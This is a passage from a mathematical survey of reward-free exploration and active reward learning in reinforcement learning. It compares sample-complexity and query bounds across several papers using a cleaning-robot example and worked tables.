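The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second uses the coverage property and the fact that the probabilities $P_h^\pi$ sum to 1 at each step, and so to $H$ in total. Setting the result equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $N = H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The calculation assumes nothing about the reward function except that no reward exceeds 1, so the same data give accurate values for every policy under every such reward function at once.

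The guarantee covers the values of policies from the start of the episode, which are all an agent needs to choose between policies. The agent may still know nothing about some transition probabilities, such as those in a cellar it can hardly ever enter.

### The cost of preparing for everything

Jin and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs at most

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^7S^4A}{\varepsilon}$$

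episodes. The first term is for collecting the data and the second is for training the $SH$ separate learners. People usually quote only the first, which is larger when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but here that means $\varepsilon$ below $1/(S^2H^2)$. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term is $4 \times 10^{11}$ and the second is $4 \times 10^{16}$.

They also prove that every reward-free method needs on the order of $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case. An agent that knows the reward function in advance needs only about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$. Preparing for every reward function therefore multiplies the number of episodes by $S$, the number of states.

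An example shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose the lift in the robot's building stops at one of 100 floors at random, each with probability 1%, and the robot rides it 100 times. If the owner had said beforehand that 37 particular floors had reward 1 and the rest 0, the robot would estimate the value of a ride to within about 0.05. But after 100 rides, about 37 floors have never come up, and the guarantee must also hold for the reward function that gives a reward of 1 on exactly those floors. For that function, the robot estimates the value of a ride as 0, when it is about 0.37. To limit the error to about 0.05 for every possible choice of floors, the robot needs roughly 6,400 rides.

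If the agent knows the reward, it has to estimate only one average for each action. Otherwise, it has to learn the whole distribution over next states, which takes more data as the number of those states grows.

The proof of the lower bound builds on the same idea. It starts with a single state from which every action leads to each of many end states with nearly equal probability. The rewards are on the end states. An agent that can find near-optimal policies for enough different reward functions must have learned the small differences between these probabilities, which takes on the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

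Jin and colleagues then place about $S$ copies of this state at the bottom of a branching tree, all leading to the same end states. The agent knows the tree and can steer to any copy. If one copy has a reward of 1, any good policy must go there. Any copy could be the one with the reward, so the agent has to learn all of them. This gives $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. Finally, the agent stays in its end state and collects rewards there for the rest of the episode, which multiplies the reward lost through a wrong choice by about $H$. The agent therefore has to be $H$ times as accurate, which takes $H^2$ times as much data.

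### Using the exploration bonus as the reward

Running a separate learner for each state and step is wasteful, since each one has to learn its way around from nothing. Another design uses a single learner whose only reward is the exploration bonus. In Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, the agent pays itself

$$r_h(s,a) = \frac{u_h(s,a)}{H},$$

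where $u_h(s,a)$ is the bonus that an optimistic learner would normally add to its estimates. The division by $H$ keeps the invented reward between 0 and 1. As long as some part of the environment is poorly known, a policy that goes there earns a lot, and the agent follows it.

Suppose the bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits. The robot has been to the kitchen 100 times and to the cellar 4 times, and the cellar door opens on 3 tries out of 10. A trip to the kitchen earns a bonus of 0.1. A trip to the cellar earns 0.5 if the door opens, or 0.15 on average, so the robot tries the cellar. Once it has been inside 9 times, a trip to the cellar earns 0.1 on average, the same as the kitchen. If the cellar door opened only once in a million tries, a trip would earn at most a millionth on average, even if the robot had never been inside. The bonus therefore leads the agent to neglect insignificant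 states without anyone identifying them.

This is optimism, which works for learning the dynamics even though it fails when the agent has to pay to see a reward. The agent sees where its action led on every visit, so the bonus shrinks along with the agent's actual uncertainty.

Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, make the link between the bonus and the final goal explicit. Their algorithm, RF-UCRL, keeps an upper bound $E_h(s,a)$ on how wrong its estimated Q-values could be. Working backwards from the last step, where it is 0,

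$$E_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H-h,\; (H-h)\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{n_h(s,a)}} + \sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{b} E_{h+1}(s',b)\Big\}.$$

Here $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of visits, $\hat p_h$ is the estimated dynamics, and $\beta$ is a confidence level that grows roughly in proportion to $S$. The square root accounts for errors in estimating where this action leads, and the factor $H-h$ is the most reward that could still depend on those errors. The sum accounts for errors at later steps. The formula does not depend on a policy or a reward function, and Kaufmann and colleagues prove that with high probability it bounds the error for every policy and reward function.

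In each episode the agent goes where $E$ is largest. It stops once the bound at the start of the episode is at most $\varepsilon/2$, so it doesn't have to decide in advance how long to explore. The method needs on the order of $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, a factor of $H$ fewer than the method with separate learners. The algorithm closely resembles one that Claude-Nicolas Fiechter published in 1994 for finding the best policy for a single reward function.

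Kaufmann and colleagues tested RF-UCRL on a chain of 31 states. The agent started in the middle, had 20 steps per episode, and moved the wrong way 10% of the time. A random policy failed to reach the ends, but RF-UCRL sought out the states it had visited least and explored the whole chain. When it received a reward function that gave a reward of 1 at the right-hand end, it estimated the best value nearly as well as an agent that could sample any state and action directly. An agent that received the reward while exploring did better still, because it concentrated on the right-hand side. Its data would have been poor for planning if the reward had later moved to the left.

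### One reward function that stays hidden

The lower bound applies to an agent that has to be ready for every reward function. The robot's owner has only one, which the robot can't see during exploration. Jin and colleagues noted that their proof doesn't cover this easier case, and asked whether an agent could avoid the extra factor of $S$ there.

It can. In Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent explores without rewards and then has to find good policies for $N$ reward functions that don't depend on the data it collected. Its algorithm, UCBZero, is optimistic Q-learning with every reward set to zero. The Q-values then contain nothing but bonuses, and the agent follows them. Afterwards, it replays the stored episodes once for each task, this time with that task's rewards. The method needs on the order of

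$$\frac{H^5SA\,\log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. For a single hidden reward this is the same, up to constants and logarithms, as the bound for the version of the algorithm that sees its rewards as it explores.

The proof compares two Q-learners trained on the same data, one without rewards and one with a real reward function. The reward-free learner starts with a high estimate for every action, though the true values are all zero because it has no rewards. Zhang, Ma and Singla show that the other learner's error is never larger than the reward-free learner's. Once the reward-free learner has no large bonuses left to pursue, the data are good enough for each of the $N$ tasks.

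The number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the number of reward functions, $N$. Preparing for a million reward functions takes about 14 times as many episodes as the basic rate, since $\ln 10^6 \approx 14$. This logarithmic growth is also consistent with the lower bound of Jin and colleagues, whose proof uses a number of reward functions that is exponential in $S$. If $N = e^S$, which is about $10^{43}$ reward functions for 100 states, then $\log N = S$ and the bound regains its factor of $S$.

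In this setting, the agent receives one noisy reward sample per stored transition for each task, rather than the reward functions themselves. Zhang, Ma and Singla prove that the factor $\log N$ is then unavoidable, even if the agent already knows the dynamics perfectly. With enough tasks, the samples for some of them will make a bad action look good by chance, so no fixed amount of data is enough for an unlimited number of tasks. Jin and colleagues showed that a fixed amount can be enough if the agent receives the exact reward functions.

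Terminology in this area is inconsistent. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "reward-free" and "reward-agnostic" interchangeably, but other authors use "reward-agnostic" only when the number of reward functions is limited. The second usage is more helpful because the two problems differ by a factor of $S$.

### Closing the gap in the horizon

By June 2020, the dependence on $S$, $A$ and $\varepsilon$ was settled for small $\varepsilon$, and the remaining question was the power of $H$. The upper bounds scaled with $H^5$ or $H^4$, and the lower bound scaled with $H^2$.

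Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) reduced the upper bound to $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*. RF-UCRL allows for an error that loses the whole remaining return at every step. This is too cautious, because an episode's return lies between 0 and $H$, so its total variance is at most $H^2$. Algorithms that know the reward use this fact by estimating how much the later return varies, but an agent without rewards can't calculate that. Ménard and colleagues instead bound the square of the error, which shrinks like $1/n$ with the number of visits $n$, rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

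Their exploration bonus is therefore proportional to $1/n$. After 100 visits it has fallen to a hundredth of its original size, where the usual bonus would have fallen to a tenth, so the agent moves on to other actions sooner. The proved guarantee is still far from practical, because it multiplies $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ by a constant of more than 80 million.

Whether $H^3$ was the best possible depended on whether the dynamics could change from step to step. When an action's effects are the same at every step, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reached $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, matching the lower bound. The other algorithms also allow effects that change between steps, so the study door could behave differently at 6 and at 7 o'clock. The agent then has $H$ times as many probabilities to learn, so several authors expected the lower bound to rise by a factor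 of $H$.

Ridel and Cohen proved this in 2026. They changed the tree construction so that the agent can choose how long to wait at the start, and the probabilities at the bottom of the tree depend on when it arrives. A reward function can then require the agent to leave at one particular step or lose at least 1. Since the agent doesn't know which step that will be, it has to learn about all of them, and the lower bound becomes $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. For reward-free exploration with a finite number of states, the upper and lower bounds now agree up to constants and logarithms.

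Similar progress was made for a limited number of reward functions. In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) reached $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, which is the best possible even for one reward function that the agent knows from the start. Their agent first estimates how often various policies would visit each state, then uses those estimates to choose the mix of policies that gives the most useful data. When the rewards arrive, it plans pessimistically, subtracting a penalty where data are scarce. Pessimism suits this stage because the agent can no longer collect data to check optimistic estimates.

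The drawback is a second term of $H^6S^4A^4/\varepsilon$. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it is larger than the first term unless $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-11}$. Ridel and Cohen reduce it to $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$, which is smaller than the first term once $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.001. They replace the many separate runs of a learner with a single run that gives each action an invented reward of $1/(c + n)$, where $n$ is the number of visits so far and $c$ is a constant. Every episode then helps explore the whole environment.

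The table gives the leading term of each bound for dynamics that may change from step to step, without constants or logarithms. The last column uses the same 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Result | Reward functions covered | Episodes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues | Any | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Any | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $4 \times 10^{10}$ |
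| Ménard and colleagues | Any | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $4 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Lower bound of Ridel and Cohen | Any | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $4 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Zhang, Ma and Singla | $N$, fixed in advance | $H^5SA\log N/\varepsilon^2$ | $4 \times 10^{9} \times \log N$ |
| Li and colleagues | A limited number, fixed in advance | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $4 \times 10^{7}$ |

The last row is optimistic at this accuracy. Even with the improvement by Ridel and Cohen, the second term is $4 \times 10^9$, so the bound for a few reward functions is no better than the bound for all of them. It becomes better only when the agent needs a more precise answer.

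If a person has to approve each new policy before the robot runs it, the number of policy changes matters as well as the number of episodes. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024) describes a reward-free algorithm that changes its policy only about $HSA$ times, or 4,000 times in the example, and matches the $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of Jin and colleagues.

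### Too many states for a table

A robot with a camera has far more possible states than it could ever visit, so any bound that grows with $S$ is useless. The robot has to generalise from states it has seen to similar ones. The simplest model theorists use for this is the *linear MDP*. Each state-action pair has a list of $d$ known numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and both the reward and the next-state probabilities are weighted sums of those features with unknown weights.

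The algorithm of Wang and colleagues, with the bonus as its reward, works in this model. The bonus is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where the matrix $\Lambda$ adds up $\phi\phi^{\top}$ over all past visits at that step, plus the identity matrix. It is large when the features point in a direction that the agent has rarely seen. If every state and action had a feature of its own, it would reduce to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, the familiar bonus for $N$ visits. The method needs on the order of $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, however many states there are. It doesn't pay off for a small table, where $d = SA$ and the bound is much worse than that of Jin and colleagues.

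Wang and colleagues also show that if the features describe only the optimal Q-values, and not the dynamics, any reward-free method can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially, even when the dynamics are deterministic. An agent that sees its rewards can solve the same deterministic problems with a polynomial number of episodes. So can a reward-free agent with a simulator that lets it try any action in any state without first reaching it. Wang and colleagues conclude that features for reward-free learning may have to include information about the dynamics.

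In a *linear mixture MDP*, the true dynamics are an unknown blend of $d$ known models. An engineer might have simulators of ten similar buildings and expect the real one to be some mixture of them. *Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that needs on the order of $d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and proves that no method can do better when $d$ is larger than $H$ and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The agent discards its data and keeps only its estimated model, which any planning program can then use. The method of Wang and colleagues instead relies on a special planner that goes back to the recorded episodes.

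The usefulness of a visit depends on which later states are valuable, which the agent doesn't know without rewards. Their algorithm therefore searches for the assignment of values that would make the agent's uncertainty largest. This optimisation problem is hard in general, and solving a simpler approximation increases the number of episodes by a factor of $d$. The lower bound of Chen and colleagues applies when the dynamics may change from step to step. For dynamics that stay the same throughout the episode, *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) later reached $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

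*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that, in linear MDPs, exploring without a reward is no harder in the worst case than learning with a known one. This is compatible with the extra factor of $S$ in tabular MDPs, which are a special case of linear MDPs. For a given number of features, the hardest linear MDPs are already so hard with a known reward that hiding it does not make the worst case harder.

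Others have gone beyond linear models. Chen and colleagues credit Qiu and colleagues (2021) with the first reward-free algorithm with guarantees for kernel methods and neural networks, and work on more general function classes followed in 2022. In practice, many researchers use reward-free methods without guarantees. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a line of work that trains a network on reward-free data to represent which states the best policy for each possible reward function would visit. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) trains a single policy to visit a wide range of the states it can reach. In navigation tasks with sparse rewards, including some where the agent sees only pixels, this policy was a better starting point for later learning than those from standard reward-free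 methods.

### When rewards come free with visits

Reward-free exploration leaves out the reward to isolate the difficulty of exploring, not because rewards are hard to obtain. Jin and colleagues say that their results also hold when the agent observes rewards as it explores, because "learning the reward is typically not the statistical barrier to efficient RL". To explore well, an agent has to take every action in every significant state many times anyway, and it can average the rewards it sees on those visits. The reward function also has fewer entries to learn. With 100 states and 4 actions, it has 400 entries if it doesn't change with time, while the dynamics have 40,000.

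Zhang, Ma and Singla qualify this remark for many tasks, since $N$ reward functions have $N$ times as many entries as one and, for large enough $N$, more entries than the dynamics. The remark also depends on a more basic assumption, that the agent sees its reward for free on each visit. Under that assumption, it is enough to compare amounts of data, as the remark does.

UCBZero is impractical when reward queries have a cost, because it uses a reward for every transition it has stored. In the example, that means about $4 \times 10^{10}$ rewards for a single task. The robot could in principle collect that many transitions by itself, but no owner could supply the rewards. An agent that already has a good model of the dynamics doesn't have to ask about every visit, and may need rewards for only a small part of what it has seen. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward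 Learning* (2023) takes this approach, exploring without a reward signal first and choosing its queries afterwards.

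## Exploring first and specifying the reward afterwards

An *explore-then-specify scheme* finishes exploring the dynamics before it asks anyone about the reward. For example, a robot might explore its building without rewards, recording where it went, what it did there and where it ended up. It can't choose a policy yet because it doesn't know what its owner values, but it can pick its questions from the whole record. The dynamics mostly determine how many episodes the scheme needs, and the reward function determines how many queries it needs.

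### Choosing questions from the record

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, by Dingwen Kong and Lin Yang, gives a complete scheme with guarantees. In the first phase, the agent runs and stores $K$ episodes, following its exploration bonuses as in UCBZero. For each step of the episode, this gives it a pool of $K$ state-action pairs that it could ask about.

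In the second phase, a person labels some of these pairs "good" or "bad". The true reward for a pair $z = (s,a)$ is either 1 or 0, but the person's answers are noisy. Let $f^*(z)$ be the probability that the person calls $z$ good. The true reward is 1 if this probability is above one half and 0 otherwise. The agent doesn't know $f^*$, but it knows a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that contains it. In one simple case, every function in the class has the form

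$$f(z) = \frac{\langle \phi(z), w\rangle + 1}{2},$$

where $\phi(z)$ is a list of $d$ known features of the pair and $w$ is a list of $d$ unknown weights. For the cleaning robot, the features might be the amount of dust left, the number of objects moved and the noise it made.

The agent picks its questions one at a time. Once it has picked a set $\mathcal{Z}_{k-1}$ of $k-1$ questions, it gives every pair in the pool the score

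$$b_k(z) = \max_{f, f' \in \mathcal{F}} |f(z) - f'(z)| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{z' \in \mathcal{Z}_{k-1}} \big(f(z') - f'(z')\big)^2 \le \beta^2.$$

The condition allows only functions that roughly agree on the questions picked so far, and $\beta$ sets how closely they must agree. The score is the most that two such functions can differ on $z$. The agent picks the pair $z$ with the highest score and repeats. If all its questions so far were about dust, the remaining functions make similar predictions about dust, so the next question will be about a noisy room or one where the robot moved a lot of objects.

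The score the agent uses to choose questions doesn't depend on the person's answers, so the agent can choose all its questions before getting any answers and ask them in one batch. It fits a function to the answers by least squares and assigns a reward of 1 wherever the fitted probability is above one half. Then it plans with those rewards and the stored transitions, without running any more episodes.

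### Why more accuracy needs no more queries

The number of queries depends on how varied the functions in $\mathcal{F}$ are, which Kong and Yang measure with the *eluder dimension*. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which every pair is independent of those before it. A pair is independent of the earlier ones if two functions in the class can be close on all the earlier pairs and still be further apart on the new one.

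For weighted sums of $d$ features, the eluder dimension is about $d$, because answers in $d$ linearly independent directions determine the rest. For a table with a separate unknown entry for every state and action, it is the number of entries, because knowing one entry doesn't help predict another. The proof also uses a second measure, how fast the number of distinguishable functions grows as smaller differences between them are counted. For weighted sums of features, this is also of order $d$. I write $\dim$ for the larger of the two measures.

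The other important quantity is the *margin* $\Delta$. Kong and Yang assume that

$$\big|f^*(z) - \tfrac12\big| > \Delta \quad \text{for every state and action.}$$

An expert who always answers correctly at least 80% of the time gives a margin of about 0.3, and someone who answers almost at random gives a margin near 0. With these two quantities, the total number of queries is at most of order

$$\frac{H \dim^2}{\Delta^2},$$

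up to logarithms. The factor $H$ appears because the reward function may be different at every step.

The proof first bounds the sum of the scores of the first $N$ questions by about $\dim\sqrt{N}$. A pair's score never rises as the agent picks more questions, so after $N$ questions the highest score in the pool is at most the average score of those questions, which is about $\dim/\sqrt{N}$. When $N$ is of order $\dim^2/\Delta^2$, the remaining disagreement is smaller than the margin. The fitted probability is then on the correct side of one half for every pair in the pool, so the agent has every stored reward exactly right.

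This is why the target accuracy $\varepsilon$ doesn't appear in the bound. Once the stored rewards have no error left, a more accurate policy requires better knowledge of the dynamics, which the agent gets from more episodes. For a finite table of states, the number of episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon}.$$

The table below uses the same building as before, with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and a reward with $\dim = 5$. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

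| Accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Margin $\Delta$ | Episodes | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | $8 \times 10^8$ | 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | $4.4 \times 10^{10}$ | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | $8 \times 10^8$ | 100,000 |

By the earlier estimate, UCBZero would need about $4 \times 10^{10}$ rewards in the first case.

In paid bandits, the query costs of the best agent grow with the number of rounds, whereas Kong and Yang's agent needs only a fixed number of queries. The paid-bandit result relies on arms whose average rewards get closer together as the number of rounds grows, and Kong and Yang's assumptions rule out such arms. Every action is worth exactly 0 or 1, and the person's answers always favour the correct value by more than $\Delta$. Under these assumptions, the number of queries an agent needs to compare two actions doesn't depend on how many rounds it then plays.

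### How much the margin hides

The same authors extend the scheme to finer rewards, which can take the values $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$. The person picks one of these values, and the agent rounds the average answer to the nearest. The average must stay more than $\Delta$ away from every rounding boundary. The boundaries are $1/n$ apart, so $\Delta$ must be below $1/(2n)$. For rewards in steps of a tenth, $\Delta$ must be below 0.05, which makes the factor $1/\Delta^2$ greater than 400. The query bound has no explicit accuracy term, but finer rewards increase it by requiring a smaller margin.

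The agent also needs the margin $\Delta$ to decide how many questions to ask. If $\Delta$ is unknown, the agent can try $1/2$, then $1/4$, and so on, running the whole scheme for each guess. After fitting the answers, it stops if every fitted probability in the pool is far enough from one half for the current guess, and otherwise moves on to the next guess. With a true margin of 0.05, it stops at the fifth guess at the latest. The query counts for guesses of $1/2$ to $1/32$ add up to only about 3.4 times the count for a known margin, but the person has to answer up to five batches instead of one.

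The harder case is a reward with no margin. An owner may be undecided about some half-clean rooms, so that $f^*$ passes smoothly through one half. Kong and Yang assume that every policy rarely meets such borderline cases, and they choose a margin so small that only a few stored pairs fall inside it. The resulting query bound again depends on $S$, $A$ and $\varepsilon$, and it grows at least as fast as the square of the number of episodes. It therefore no longer guarantees fewer queries than asking about every stored step once.

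### Small simulations

Kong and Yang tested the scheme on randomly generated problems with two steps, 20 states and five reward features. The agent had 10 actions at the first step and 3 at the second. It explored for 2,000 environment steps and then asked its questions. For comparison, a passive version picked its questions at random from the same record. The reported figures are averages over 100 trials:

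- With a margin of 0.05, the active version needed about 70 queries to find a policy within 0.02 of the best. The passive version needed about 200.
- With the same margin, about 150 queries brought the active version within 0.01 of the best.
- With 100 queries, the average error was 0.05 for a margin of 0.02, 0.02 for a margin of 0.05, and 0.005 for a margin of 0.1.

The agent used 150 queries and 2,000 environment steps, which supports the claim that an agent can learn with far fewer labels than steps. The ratio means little, though, because the experimenters fixed the 2,000 steps in advance. The problems are also tiny, since the agent always starts in the same state and can meet at most 10 state-action pairs at the first step and 60 at the second. I find the comparison with the theory more informative. For $H = 2$, $\dim = 5$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, the leading term of the bound is 20,000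 queries, more than a hundred times what the agent needed. The theorem requires every stored label to be right, but a policy can be within 0.01 of the best with a few labels wrong.

In practice the ratio of environment steps to human answers can be far larger. Kong and Yang offer their theorem as a partial explanation for systems such as PEBBLE, which learns complex tasks from hundreds or thousands of human answers over about a million environment steps.

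### Comparing whole episodes

A person may find it hard to call a single action good or bad, and easier to say which of two complete attempts went better. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration from questions in this setting, with an algorithm called REGIME. They assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that people prefer episode $\tau_1$ to episode $\tau_0$ with probability

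$$\sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of the episode. This is the Bradley–Terry model. People choose at random between two equally good episodes, and they prefer an episode that is better by 1 about 73% of the time. REGIME works as follows:

1. Learn a model of the transition probabilities with any reward-free method.
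2. Use the model to estimate each policy's expected features $\hat\phi(\pi)$, meaning the features that the policy would meet on average at each step.
3. Pick the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. Repeat until there are $N$ pairs.
4. Run each pair of policies once in the real environment and record the two episodes.
5. Ask people which episode they prefer in each of the $N$ pairs.
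6. Find the reward weights that make the answers most likely, and plan with them in the learned model.

In the third step, REGIME uses a score similar to the exploration bonus for linear MDPs to measure how poorly the pairs of policies chosen so far cover a new pair. For a pair with feature difference $v = \hat\phi(\pi_0) - \hat\phi(\pi_1)$, the score is $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$, where $\Sigma$ is the sum of $vv^\top$ over the chosen pairs plus $\lambda$ times the identity matrix. Choosing a pair lowers the score of every pair whose feature difference points in a similar direction.

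Suppose the robot has two features, a clean kitchen and a clean study, and three policies: do the kitchen, try the study, or stay in the dock. Its model says that the study door opens 8 times in 10, so the expected features are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 0.8)$ and $(0, 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are:

| | Kitchen and study | Kitchen and dock | Study and dock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pair | 3.28 | 2.00 | 1.28 |
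| Second pair | 0.77 | 1.07 | 0.90 |

The robot first picks the kitchen and the study. The answer will help it compare the two rooms, but it won't show whether either is worth leaving the dock for, so the second pair is the kitchen and the dock. The robot chooses both pairs before asking any questions, and it needs the dynamics to do so because the 0.8 comes from its model of the door.

### Human answers with and without separation

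*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) analyses a method that learns the dynamics and the reward together. In each round, the agent keeps the set of policies that could still be the best and runs the two it is most uncertain about. It asks for one preference between the resulting episodes, then updates its model of the dynamics and its reward weights. If the regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{CT}$, the average loss per round is at most $\sqrt{C/T}$, so about $C/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough for a loss of $\varepsilon$. Zhan and colleagues use this conversion to compare the two methods. The last two columns of the table are for 100 states, 10 actions, $d = 10$ and $\kappa \approx 5.1$, and leave out constants, logarithms and the common factor $1/\varepsilon^2$.

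| Method | Pairs of episodes | Human answers | Pairs of episodes, example | Human answers, example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Zhan and colleagues | $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ | $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000,000 | 2,600 |

Nearly all of the million comes from the term $S^2Ad$, which accounts for learning the dynamics. If the dynamics are known in advance, the regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues no longer depends on the number of states or actions. Their method collects a preference in every round, including the many rounds that mostly help it learn the dynamics. REGIME runs as many episodes but collects preferences only on the ones it chose for learning the reward.

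The number $\kappa$ describes how little an answer can reveal. It is the largest value of $1/\sigma'(x)$ when two episodes can differ in total reward by up to $r_{\max}$, which works out at $2 + e^{r_{\max}} + e^{-r_{\max}}$, or 5.1 for $r_{\max} = 1$. (Zhan and colleagues also print a formula with $2r_{\max}$ in the exponents. It doesn't match their definition, and it would raise the 2,600 answers to about 9,100.)

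The gap between 1,000,000 and 2,600 human answers overstates what has been proved, because both figures are upper bounds. They don't show that a method that learns rewards and dynamics together must use a million answers. The comparison also leaves out the horizon $H$. REGIME's bound on human answers grows like $H^5$, while the largest term for Pacchiano and colleagues grows like $H^3$. For ten steps, with the remaining constants set to 1, the counts become about $2.6 \times 10^8$ and $10^9$, and the ratio falls from 390 to 4. REGIME still has the advantage that its bound doesn't grow with the number of states. Going from 100 to 1,000 states leaves its count unchanged and multiplies the other by 100.

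Finding the pair of policies with the highest score is also computationally intractable, even for a finite table of states, as Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method draws reward weights at random and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for them. It needs on the order of $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is more than $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ in the example but less whenever $\kappa$ is larger than $d$. A second version collects many pairs of episodes before asking for preferences on the most informative ones. On a simulated pole-balancing task, it matched or beat the versions that queried every pair, with far fewer queries, although a program generated the preferences from the true reward. It explores again after each batch, so it only partly separates exploration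 from learning the reward.

### Conditions for separating the two phases

Both schemes need people to answer questions about the past. Kong and Yang's agent asks about steps it took long ago, and REGIME's experts watch recordings. Kong and Yang's version for large state spaces also pairs each stored state with a random action, so the person has to judge actions that the agent never took there. Krueger and colleagues allowed questions only about the current action, which means the agent has to go back to each state it wants to ask about. The robot would need about 125 evenings to ask a hundred questions about the study, because the door opens 8 times in 10, and about 10,000 evenings to ask a hundred questions about a room it can reach one evening in a hundred. The number of queries stays the same, but the robot needs more episodes, even though it knows the building and can plan the trips well.

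The schemes also need a reward that is simple in features the agent already has. Without such features, the reward in the building with 100 states and 4 actions is a table with $\dim = 400$, and Kong and Yang's bound rises from 2,800 queries to 18 million. That is far more than a table needs. The agent could ask 70 times about each of the 4,000 combinations of state, action and step and take the majority answer. If each answer is right 80% of the time, the chance of any mistake is about 0.01%. This takes 280,000 queries, still a hundred times the leading term with five good features. If the features leave out something the owner cares about, such as a stain that the sensors miss, the true $f^*$ isn't in the class and the guarantee no longer holds, however many questions the agent asks.

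Large rewards cause a different problem for comparisons, because $\kappa$ grows exponentially with $r_{\max}$:

| Largest total reward $r_{\max}$ | $\kappa$ | Human answers, $\kappa^2d^2$ with $d = 10$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.1 | 2,600 |
| 5 | 150 | 2.3 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 49 billion |

At $r_{\max} = 5$, the answers needed to learn the reward already outnumber the million that separation saves, because people nearly always prefer the much better episode, whatever the exact difference. An episode that is better by 10 loses about one comparison in 22,000, and one that is better by 9 loses about one in 8,100, so telling the two differences apart takes tens of thousands of answers.

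Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, avoid this problem for language models, where each comparison is between two answers to a prompt. Their method compares each new answer with one from a policy that it regularly improves. The two answers are then close in quality, so the preference is informative, and the number of comparisons grows only polynomially with the size of the rewards. Li and Yan's method compares neighbouring policies for a similar reason. But the learner can't improve the comparison policy until it has seen some answers, so it can't collect all its comparisons in a single batch.

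Zhan and colleagues offer a remedy that still collects the feedback in one batch. People compare two actions in the same state, so $\kappa$ depends on how much worse a single action can be than the best one. This is often much less than the total reward of an episode, because a good policy can recover from one mistake. However, people have to judge each action as if the best policy took over afterwards. Someone who knows the task well may be able to do that, but in an unfamiliar task nobody knows the best policy yet.

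Finally, the guarantees don't count the reward the agent loses while exploring. Suppose the agent explores for $K$ of its $n$ episodes, losing up to $H$ in each, and then follows a policy whose shortfall per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. As in the query-then-commit plan, the total loss grows like $n^{2/3}$ even with the best $K$. An agent that observes its rewards without paying for them and uses them to direct its exploration can keep the growth to $\sqrt{n}$. Exploring first therefore makes most sense when losing reward during exploration matters little, as in a simulator.

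### Batches, idle experts and several tasks

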